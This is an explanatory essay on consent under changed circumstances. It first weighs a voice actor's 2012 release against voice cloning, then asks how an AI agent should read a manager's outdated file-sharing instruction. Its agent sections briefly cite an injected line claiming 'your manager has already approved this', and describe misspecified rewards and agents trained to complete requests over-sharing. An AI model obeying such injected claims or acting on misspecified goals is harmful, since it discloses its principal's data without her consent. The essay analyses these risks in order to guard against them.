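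The training is harder to classify. If the model's voices resemble nobody in particular, the company is copying and analysing the recordings, and the actor has already waived at least some of her objection to copying, so to object to the training she would have to identify another obligation that it breaches. But if the company fine-tunes a model to speak in her voice, the training is part of making that voice, and she can object to both for the same reason.

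### What the signer would have said

The company might argue that the actor would have agreed if anyone had asked her in 2012. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, begins with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. She cannot consent, but it seems doctors may treat her because she would have consented if awake.

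The standard objection is that hypothetical consent is "no consent at all", a phrase Enoch adapts from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's criticism of hypothetical contracts. Consent is a power that changes nothing until someone uses it, just as it does not help a thirsty person to hear that there would have been water in other circumstances.

A further objection is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. The patient would have consented because she wants to live, and that wish seems to justify the transfusion by itself. Enoch replies by comparing hypothetical consent to solubility. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble, but its solubility may still be the best explanation of a biological fact. Similarly, the patient might have agreed out of fear of death, duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible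 in all these cases, what matters is that she would have agreed, whatever her reason.

Enoch gives hypothetical consent a limited defence. He thinks consent protects both sovereignty, which means having the last word on one's own affairs, and nonalienation, which means living by the commitments one identifies with. If his daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health, she overrides his sovereignty, although none of his deep commitments is at stake. Hypothetical consent cannot replace a sovereign decision, but it can help others avoid violating someone's deep commitments.

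Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both have refused a transfusion, a Christian Scientist on religious grounds and a man who is merely afraid of needles. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the man, but he finds it much more troubling to treat the Christian Scientist, because her refusal would have come from a commitment central to who she is.

While the actor is alive and reachable, her sovereignty largely settles the matter. The company can ask her, and a guess about her answer is a poor reason not to ask. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would happily lend a book if asked but would resent anyone who borrowed it without asking. Some academics whose publishers licensed their books without telling them may have felt the same way.

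If the actor has died, her commitments matter more than her likes and dislikes. Suppose she campaigned against gambling for decades. Using her synthetic voice to advertise a casino would be a serious wrong, even if a court read her release broadly enough to allow it. If she had merely disliked hearing recordings of herself, that would be a much weaker reason not to use her voice.

The company must also decide which version of her to imagine. In 2012, the actor knew nothing about speech models and might have ignored a line about training. If someone had accurately described the models of 2026 to her then, she might have refused or asked for ten times the fee. By 2026 she understands the technology, but she also knows how her career turned out and may remember herself as more cautious than she was.

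Enoch's general test is to ask why actual consent matters in a given case, and then whether the imagined consent serves the same concern. This seems to favour imagining the actor as informed but with the values she held in 2012, since the exercise is meant to correct her ignorance. But the test does not settle what the company would have offered to pay her, and without knowing that, it is hard to know whether she would have signed.

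### Advance directives

The closest precedent for applying consent after circumstances have changed comes from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes an advance directive as instructions people leave about their future care in case they lose the capacity to decide for themselves. The signer often has to imagine a condition, such as severe dementia, that she has never experienced.

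Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argues that respecting autonomy requires others to follow the instructions a person gave while competent, because autonomy protects people's ability to shape a whole life by their own values. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions in writing. An accident then leaves the man deranged, and he demands a transfusion. If he would later recover and be appalled that he had received blood, Dworkin thinks doctors would violate his autonomy by giving it to him. The earlier refusal stands because he did not change his mind while he was competent. If he had pleaded for the transfusion with a clear head, that plea would have replaced the refusal.

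Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy, and he accepts that it can require doctors to withhold life-prolonging care from a patient with dementia who begs for it. He allows that there may be other good reasons to give the care.

The debate often centers on a woman called Margo, whose case Carter (2022) describes in *Advance Directives*. Margo had Alzheimer's disease and painted the same picture every day. A medical student who met her thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin later imagined that she had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment, and he concluded that doctors should follow it.

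Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replied that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy life. She gives several reasons in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018). People often overestimate how much an illness will damage their well-being, and many adapt better than they expected. They may also forget the values behind their instructions and come to care about other things.

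Carter adds that a preference can be authentic even if it breaks with the person's earlier life. At eighteen, Carter was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a career in music, but later dropped the idea.

Dworkin defends old decisions, but his view helps the actor more than the company. He requires "an actual past decision contemplating the circumstances" that the patient now faces. In one case he discusses, a family argued that a man who had loved physical activity would not have wanted to go on living without it. Dworkin considers this speculation about what the man would have chosen, not precedent autonomy. By the same standard, signing a contract that covers "media now known or hereafter devised" is not a decision about a machine that speaks as the signer. Peter Cushing's 1993 agreement comes much closer to such a decision because it dealt expressly with computer-generated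 imagery.

Dresser's reasons apply less neatly. Her general point that people judge unfamiliar futures badly fits the actor well, but her evidence is that people expect disability to be worse than it turns out to be. A narrator in 2012 was more likely to make the opposite mistake and underestimate what a voice clone could do to her work.

The actor is also still competent, so nobody has to choose between her past and present wishes on her behalf. But unlike a competent patient, who can normally revoke a directive without depriving anyone of something they paid for, she sold her permission. She cannot fairly take back the right to sell the audiobooks while keeping the fee, however much her values have changed.

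Someone who expects to change her mind can try to allow for that in the document she signs. Wijsbek (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, quotes the directive of a Dutch woman he calls Mrs Cornel, who updated it in January 2015 to ask for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right". Severe dementia could leave her unable to judge this, so it might be unclear whether the time had ever come. A release that allows new uses "with the performer's approval" has a similar weakness if the performer dies, so it should name someone to decide in her place.

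### The 2012 release under each theory

The table shows whether the actor's 2012 clause permits each of the company's plans.

| What decides the matter | Training a general speech model | Selling a synthetic version of her voice |
|---|---|---|
| Her intention | Only if she meant to allow copying for any purpose | Almost certainly not |
| The public meaning of the words | Probably, because "reproduce" has no stated purpose | No, because new sentences are not "the Recordings" |
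| The evidence of what she meant | Uncertain | No |
| What she would have said | Depends on the price and on what she knew | A guess cannot replace asking her |
| A past decision about these circumstances | No | No |

The theories all imply that she did not permit the synthetic voice, so that conclusion is fairly secure. They would give different answers if her contract had included an exhibit on voice replication that she never read, as happened to one audiobook narrator. Theories based on public meaning would then favour the company, while those based on intention would favour her.

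On Dougherty's account, the answer would depend on what the company could reasonably conclude from her signature. If it knew that narrators rarely read the exhibits and did not point this one out, it had weak evidence that she meant to allow a clone. Dougherty's answer is probably the best of the three, because it protects companies that explain unusual terms and gives other companies a reason to explain theirs.

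The accounts disagree mainly about training. The company has the stronger case under the public-meaning account. Under the mental account, the answer depends on how one describes the narrator's intention. If she thought "they may copy this", her consent covers training, but if she thought "they may make audiobooks", it does not. She may not have had either thought clearly, and only she can report what she thought. A company with a thousand narrators cannot manage its archive according to what each of them privately thought.

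On the evidential account, the company should consider what rights narrators usually sold in 2012 and what harm a mistake would do. The narrator's recordings would be a tiny part of a general training set, so the company needs less evidence than it would to clone her voice. It can also write to her, which costs almost nothing. But her answer in 2026 would only be evidence of what she meant in 2012, and weaker evidence than an answer given before she signed, because she now has a financial reason to remember giving a narrow permission.

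Dworkin requires a past decision about the circumstances, which is too strict for ordinary commercial permissions. This requirement would stop the company from selling the narration in a file format invented in 2013. It does suit decisions about life and death, and arguably decisions about who may speak as the actor.

### Whether payment can repair missing consent

Suppose the company sells the synthetic voice without asking the actor, but pays the actor a fair share of the income. Payment can make up for a loss, but it does not restore what Enoch calls sovereignty. Similarly, if someone takes a neighbour's car for the day and leaves a generous rental fee on her doormat, the neighbour may be better off, but she can still complain that the decision was hers.

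The idea of a fair price also presupposes a willing seller. If a narrator would not license her voice for any fee, the market rate shows only what other narrators would have accepted.

How far payment can settle a complaint depends partly on what the person gave up. The review *Green Light Ethics* explains that the philosopher Hallie Liberto distinguishes transferring property from permissive consent, such as inviting someone into one's home. The session musicians gave their labels ownership of the recordings, so their remaining complaint is mainly about money, which could largely settle it. The actor never transferred her voice, so payment alone cannot settle her complaint.

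Payment can better make up for missing consent when a person's data is used for general training. If nobody can recognise her in the model, her main interest is probably in sharing the profits, and her refusal would hardly change the product. A levy could then be fair, although the permission would come from the law and not from her.

The original fee is evidence of what she sold. An unusually high fee in 2012 would support a wider reading of the release, but a payment in 2026 is no evidence of what she meant in 2012.

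A later payment can, however, come with real consent. If the company explains what it has done and she freely accepts its offer, she can settle her claim for past sales and permit future ones. Her acceptance does not make the earlier sales permissible when they were made, and a payment is little evidence of consent if the company sends it and treats her silence as agreement. The company should pay her for past sales whatever she decides about future ones, because otherwise she might have to license her voice to collect money it already owes her.

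## How an AI agent should read instructions its principal wrote for other conditions

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone, such as answering email or sharing documents, without that person directing each step. It often works from standing instructions, which can go out of date as licences do. Suppose a manager tells her agent in January to "share files with anyone on the project", when everyone on the project is a colleague. In June a supplier's AI tool, which keeps whatever it receives on the supplier's servers, joins the project and requests the design files. The manager's instruction covers the tool as worded, but she wrote it when only colleagues could request files.

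The manager, who gives the instructions, is the principal, and whoever acts on her behalf is the agent. Both terms come from the law of human agents, which has dealt with outdated instructions for much longer than software developers have.

### What a human agent may assume

American lawyers often start with the Restatements of Agency, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the case law. Rasmusen (1995), in *The Economics of Agency Law and Contract Formation*, points out that these summaries are influential but do not bind judges. The current edition is the third, from 2006.

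Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* reproduces, gives an agent authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and anything "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The test is how the agent reasonably understands those words and objectives when deciding what to do. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning applies. Otherwise the agent must read the words as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the circumstances and the agent's duty of loyalty. This is close to Dougherty's view that the scope of consent depends on the available evidence of what someone meant.

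For example, someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console. In a harder case, a photographer has told a business manager to endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. One cheque has a line on the back stating that endorsing it releases all claims against the publisher. The manager believes her authority covers only deposits. She probably has no authority to give up the photographer's claims, even though she was told to endorse cheques.

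The agent must also consider new facts. Rasmusen quotes the second Restatement, from 1958, under which an agent may do only "what it is reasonable for him to infer that the principal desires", given the facts the agent knows or should know "at the time he acts". The test in the third edition also depends on what the agent believes when acting. A human assistant in the manager's office would therefore have to consider that one member of the project now belongs to another company, and could not rely on what "anyone on the project" meant in January. If the manager had remarked last week that the supplier could see everything, the assistant could send the files. If the designs were secret, she should hesitate.

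### Changed circumstances and emergencies

Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of an agent who has an order to buy silver when the price doubles overnight. The principal has not cancelled the order, but the agent should not assume that it still stands. A rise of 3% would probably make no difference. The rule does not specify how large a change in circumstances must be, so the agent has to judge what the principal cared about.

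Emergencies can also widen an agent's authority. Saylor Academy's *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* explains that if something unforeseen happens and the agent cannot practicably reach the principal, the agent may do what is reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss. Some states go further and let an agent disobey instructions. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* allows this when disobedience is "clearly for the interest of his principal" and there is no time to communicate. Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) has nearly the same rule, first enacted in 1895.

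These rules suited slow communication. In *Forrestier v. Bordman* (1839), a federal court in Massachusetts held that a supercargo, who travelled with a ship's cargo and sold it for the owner, did not have to follow the exact terms of his instructions if doing so would sacrifice the owner's interests. A supercargo in a foreign port might have waited months for a reply. An AI agent can send a message in a second, so it can rarely claim that it had no way to ask, unless the principal is asleep and the decision cannot wait.

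A 1938 contract required the American importer of Mumm champagne to report any infringement of its French supplier's trade marks and recommend what to do. The French company promised to enforce the marks at its own expense. In 1941 a New York vintner, Eastern Wine, adopted a label with a red stripe much like Mumm's. The Second World War had made it impossible for the French company to sue, so the importer sued in both names. The appeal depended partly on whether the importer had authority to sue in the French company's name.

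Hand (1944), in *G. H. Mumm Champagne v. Eastern Wine Corp*, held that it did. He accepted that in peacetime only the French company could have sued in its own name. But he thought both companies wanted someone to protect the marks whatever happened, and would have intended the nearest equivalent once the agreed method became unusable. He openly added a term to the contract, writing that "courts every day substitute what they think the parties would have said".

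Saylor Academy presents the case as an example of an agent's powers in an emergency. Hand was less sure, since he was willing to assume that the contract had created no agency. The case was also easy, because the importer could sue for its own losses anyway, it shared the French company's interest in stopping the imitation, and the contract already called for a lawsuit to protect a trade mark. The manager's agent has a much weaker basis for acting, because nothing in her instruction suggests that she wants outsiders to have the files.

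An agent's act can stand even when it exceeds the agent's authority. Rasmusen describes *Watteau v. Fenwick*, an 1892 English case in which brewers had forbidden the manager of their beer-house to buy anything except bottled ales and mineral waters. He ordered cigars on credit, and the brewers had to pay for them. A court can decide who pays for cigars, but it has no comparable remedy for a disclosed secret, because nobody can make the supplier's staff forget the designs once they have seen them.

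### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, connect this legal problem to the design of AI systems. Developers often train a system with a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. The formula never captures everything people value, so a system can score well while doing something nobody wanted. Economists and lawyers have long studied the same gap in contracts. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what each side should do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people cannot foresee everything, detailed terms cost money to write, and some terms would be useless because no court could check whether anyone had kept them.

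In one of the paper's examples, a person hired to carry boxes across a room would walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract mentioned only boxes. The worker knows that breaking the vase would make the employer angry and that a court or a colleague would blame whoever broke it. A robot that earns points only for delivered boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Its designer could subtract points for breaking vases, but the robot might still knock over a lamp.

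Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on economic work on employees with several tasks. If a company pays only for results it can count, its staff neglect the rest of their work, so weaker incentives sometimes work better. The manager's agent could have a similar fault. A developer can easily count how many requests an agent completes, but may take months to discover an unwelcome disclosure. Training that rewards completed requests would therefore make the agent more likely to send the files.

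Their main proposal is to build AI that can fill gaps as people do, by connecting a particular instruction with the customs and laws around it. This is a good approach to vases, because nearly everybody agrees on how to treat them. It helps less with a new technology. People in one office may routinely give AI tools access to everything, while another office would consider this a reason to dismiss someone. Customs take time to form, so an agent can rely on them least for the uses its principal was least able to foresee.

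### A stated goal as evidence of the real one

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and other computer scientists, proposes a more exact way to read an incomplete instruction. A robot should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in the context in which the designer wrote it.

In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well on the terrain she has in mind, which has no lava. The robot then encounters lava, which her function doesn't penalize, so a robot that follows the function literally drives through it and destroys itself.

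The method starts from how Alice came to write the function. Let *w* be the goal she wrote, *t* her true goal and *M* the setting she had in mind. *V* measures how well a robot that pursues *w* in that setting would serve *t*. The chance that she writes *w* is then

P(*w* | *t*, *M*) ∝ exp(β × *V*)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is a number that is higher for more careful designers. In words, a designer is more likely to write a goal if it leads to good behaviour in the setting she is thinking about. The robot can then reason backwards with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

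P(*t* | *w*, *M*) ∝ P(*w* | *t*, *M*) × P(*t*)

P(*t*) is how likely the robot considered each possible goal before it read Alice's function.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice does not mind lava and a 50% chance that driving through it loses her 100 points (the numbers are invented). On ground without lava, her function produces the same behaviour and score in both cases, so it gives the robot no evidence about lava and the odds stay even. If a shortcut through lava would gain 3 points, its expected value is 3 − (0.5 × 100), or −47, so the robot should go round.

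The result would be different if Alice had tested her function on ground with lava and still set no penalty for lava, because her omission would be good evidence that she did not mind it. American judges reasoned similarly about old film licences by asking whether people already knew of television or home video when the licences were signed.

The experiment used small grid maps of grass, dirt and a target. The designer wrote the reward function for maps without lava, but the test maps contained it. In the harder versions, the robot had to work from noisy measurements of the ground instead of a label for each square. Robots that used inverse reward design crossed lava far less often than robots that took the written function literally.

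Those robots were also designed to be cautious. Each considered a sample of goals that Alice might have had, and chose the route whose worst result under any of those goals was the least bad. This keeps a robot out of lava, but it would also keep it away from an unfamiliar surface that was harmless or even better than dirt.

The method also assumes, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states, that the written goal leads to approximately the best behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. If the manager typed her instruction in a hurry and forgot that the project folder contained salary details, the instruction is weak evidence of what she wanted even for her colleagues.

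An agent can interpret an instruction better when it has more evidence of what its principal wants. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer wrote its reward function for clear weather. Its method lets the designer write a separate function for each environment, and combines them as several observations of one underlying goal. The manager's agent could similarly look at her instructions on other projects. If she told it in March to keep an outside contractor away from unfinished designs, that instruction is better evidence of what she would want for the supplier's tool than the word "anyone" is.

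In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the system asks the designer to compare possible reward functions and chooses the comparisons that would teach it most. This worked substantially better in unfamiliar environments than inference from a single written function. The manager is also available to answer questions, so her agent need not infer everything from a sentence she wrote in January.

### Whether to share, refuse or ask

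Suppose that in June, sharing the design files with the supplier's tool is worth 1 if the manager would approve and −10 if she would not. The agent puts the probability that she would approve at 0.7. Asking her subtracts 0.2 for the interruption and delay, and the agent then does what she says.

| Choice | If she would approve (0.7) | If she would not (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share now | 1 | −10 | −2.3 |
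| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Asking is the best choice, although she would probably say yes. Sharing at once is better only if the expected loss from a mistake is smaller than the 0.2 lost by asking. If *p* is the probability that she would approve, 10 × (1 − *p*) must be less than 0.2, so *p* must be above 0.98. Asking is better than refusing as long as *p* is above 0.2. If the agent could not ask, it should share only if *p* were above about 0.91.

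The 0.7 is only an estimate of the manager's hypothetical consent, and acting on it without asking her would be a bad bet.

When the risk is small enough, the agent does better to share without asking. If the file were a meeting agenda and an unwanted disclosure counted as a loss of only 0.5, sharing at once would be worth 0.55, slightly more than asking. An agent that asked about every agenda would be a nuisance. It would also make its more important questions less useful, because people who get too many requests start to approve them without reading. If the manager approves everything automatically, asking about the design files is worth −2.5, less than sharing them without asking.

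The agent can reduce this problem by asking once about the tool instead of asking about each file. If her answer covers the next 40 requests, the burden of asking falls to 0.005 per request. But to give her a real choice, the question must include the facts that matter, which here are that the new project member is a supplier's AI tool and that the supplier will keep copies of the designs. If the agent asked only "May I share the designs with a new project member?", she would probably say yes quickly.

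An emergency changes the value of doing nothing. Suppose the manager is asleep, the company's storage is failing, and losing the files has a value of −20. If the supplier's tool offers the only backup, sharing the files, at −2.3, is much better than refusing. The agent should still look for a less drastic option, such as copying the files to another drive inside the company, which would save them without disclosing anything.

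All of this depends on the agent's estimate. An agent that wrongly puts the probability at 0.99 will send the files without asking. An outsider may also try to make the agent overconfident. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* warns that attackers can manipulate AI agents into harming the people they serve. For example, the supplier's tool could include the sentence "your manager has already approved this" in its request.

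Developers can therefore take some decisions away from the agent. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that the ordinary design of modern software controls agents differently from the law, and perhaps more strongly. They point especially to client-server systems, in which one program sends requests to another that can refuse them. The company's file server could reject any transfer to an outside address, however confident the agent was, whereas a court can only penalise a human agent after the files have gone.

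But someone has to write the server's rules in advance too. If the server allows transfers to every account on the project list, and a colleague adds the supplier's tool to that list, the server will send the files. The server's rule then has the same gap as the manager's instruction. A rule that requires approval for each new outside recipient would work better, because it also covers tools nobody has thought of yet.

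### What developers ask of their models

The companies that make AI agents publish documents about how their models should treat instructions. Each company has to decide how much weight to give an instruction's wording, its purpose, and the option of asking the principal.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow a "chain of command", which ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users. It adds that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. This limits how far a model may reason from purposes. It can consider why the manager wanted her colleagues to have the files, but it should not override her because it thinks another outcome would be better for the world. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version, describes a model that works to understand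 the user's goals and to "clarify assumptions and uncertain details".

Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". When a business that uses Claude has failed to anticipate a situation, Claude should consider what the business would most plausibly want. Anthropic also issues guidelines on particular subjects. It wants Claude to follow these over more general ideas of helpfulness, but says they should never conflict with the constitution as a whole.

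Askell and colleagues also want Claude to avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited "or would prohibit if asked". This uses hypothetical consent only to restrict the agent. An agent that guesses its manager would object has a reason to stop, but it needs more than a guess that she would approve before it takes a risky step. That fits the file example, where a wrong disclosure does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good. Because waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on long tasks, they suggest that Claude carry on with other work or keep its choices reversible in the meantime. They think pausing is most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

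Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct sets stricter limits on how a model may complete a task. According to THE Journal's September 2026 report, the draft puts human control ahead of both a model's autonomy and task completion, and a model should let a task fail rather than get around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version for 2027.

All three approaches allow the agent to ask the manager about the design files. They differ more when the manager does not reply. Microsoft's draft suggests leaving the request unanswered. Anthropic's approach would let the agent do whatever it safely can in the meantime, perhaps preparing the files without sending them. Under OpenAI's approach, the outcome depends largely on how the model reads the manager's instruction. A model that read it only literally would send the files, because "anyone on the project"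 authorises the transfer and nobody higher in the chain has forbidden it.

### Whether agents do ask

Agents do not always behave the way their developers' documents say they should. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real programming problems with details removed from the descriptions. Asking a simulated user questions improved the agents' results by up to 74% compared with working alone, but the agents struggled to tell incomplete descriptions from complete ones.

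These were models from 2025, and later ones are far more capable. A missing detail in a programming problem also differs from an outdated permission. The manager's instruction looks complete, which probably makes its gap even harder to notice.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the agent asked at the right moments. The study also found that new users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. As people trust an agent more, they check less of its work, so they depend more on its ability to recognise an unusual case.

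### How an agent differs from a licensee

An agent with an old instruction and a company with an old licence both have broad wording from someone who did not foresee the present situation, and both can use context to narrow it. Riedl and Desai observe in *AI Agents and the Law* that both lawyers and computer scientists recognise that people give agents incomplete instructions.

The main difference is whose interests the permission serves. The production company bargained for its own benefit and paid the voice actor, so it may fairly argue for the widest reasonable reading of what it bought. An agent has a duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit, and may not use the principal's property for its own purposes or anyone else's. Judge Leval's worry about depriving a buyer of rights it had paid for does not apply to the manager's agent, which loses nothing of its own by reading her instruction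 narrowly.

Under the third Restatement of Agency, a principal can normally cancel an agent's authority at any time, even after agreeing not to. The Restatement treats a "power given as security" separately. Someone holds this kind of power for their own or a third person's benefit, for example to secure a debt, and the person who gave it generally cannot revoke it. A paid licence is more like this kind of power than like an ordinary instruction.

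Agency law is also stricter about broad consent in advance. A principal can agree to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as an agent's use of confidential files for its own business. But section 8.06 requires the agent to act in good faith and disclose the important facts. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act that both could expect in the ordinary course of their relationship. A clause covering every use "now known or hereafter devised" would probably fail this test. The voice actor has no such protection, because the production company was her customer, not her agent.

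An agent can ask what its principal meant before it acts, while the principal is alive, available and able to prevent the harm. Courts usually read a licence after the licensee has acted, when one side has made money and the other wants a share. The judge may have to guess what people meant decades ago, as Friendly did when nobody could remember the *Maytime* negotiations. A company with an old licence can ask too, but unlike a loyal agent it has a reason not to, because it would lose a product if the answer were no.

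This also means that the agent should raise an unforeseen use with the manager, who should not have to write the exception in advance. Rasmusen suggests that the law should often place the loss from a mistake on whoever could have avoided it most easily. He applies the idea to principals and the outsiders who deal with their agents, but it also works between a principal and her agent. The manager would have had to imagine in January every kind of member that might later join the project, while in June the agent has the tool's request in front of it and can send her one message.

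The comparison with a human agent has limits. The Restatement defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for someone else, and software is not a legal person. An AI agent cannot pay damages or lose a professional licence, so the threat of punishment does not keep it loyal.

The agent's loyalty may also be divided. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with the parties behind an AI agent other than the person it openly serves, and that their presence undermines the law's aims. She would adapt its existing tools rather than abandon them. If the company that developed the manager's agent also sold the supplier's tool, the company would benefit if the agent shared files freely. A human agent in that position would have to tell the manager about the conflict before relying on her consent.

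Asking the principal also settles only what the principal has the power to allow. Suppose the production company uses an agent to manage its archive and tells it to prepare "all recordings we hold" for training a speech model. The agent notices that the voice actor's contract dates from 2012 and asks whether to include her narration. If the company says yes, the agent knows what its principal wants, but the actor hasn't permitted anything more than she had before, so the company would still have to ask her.
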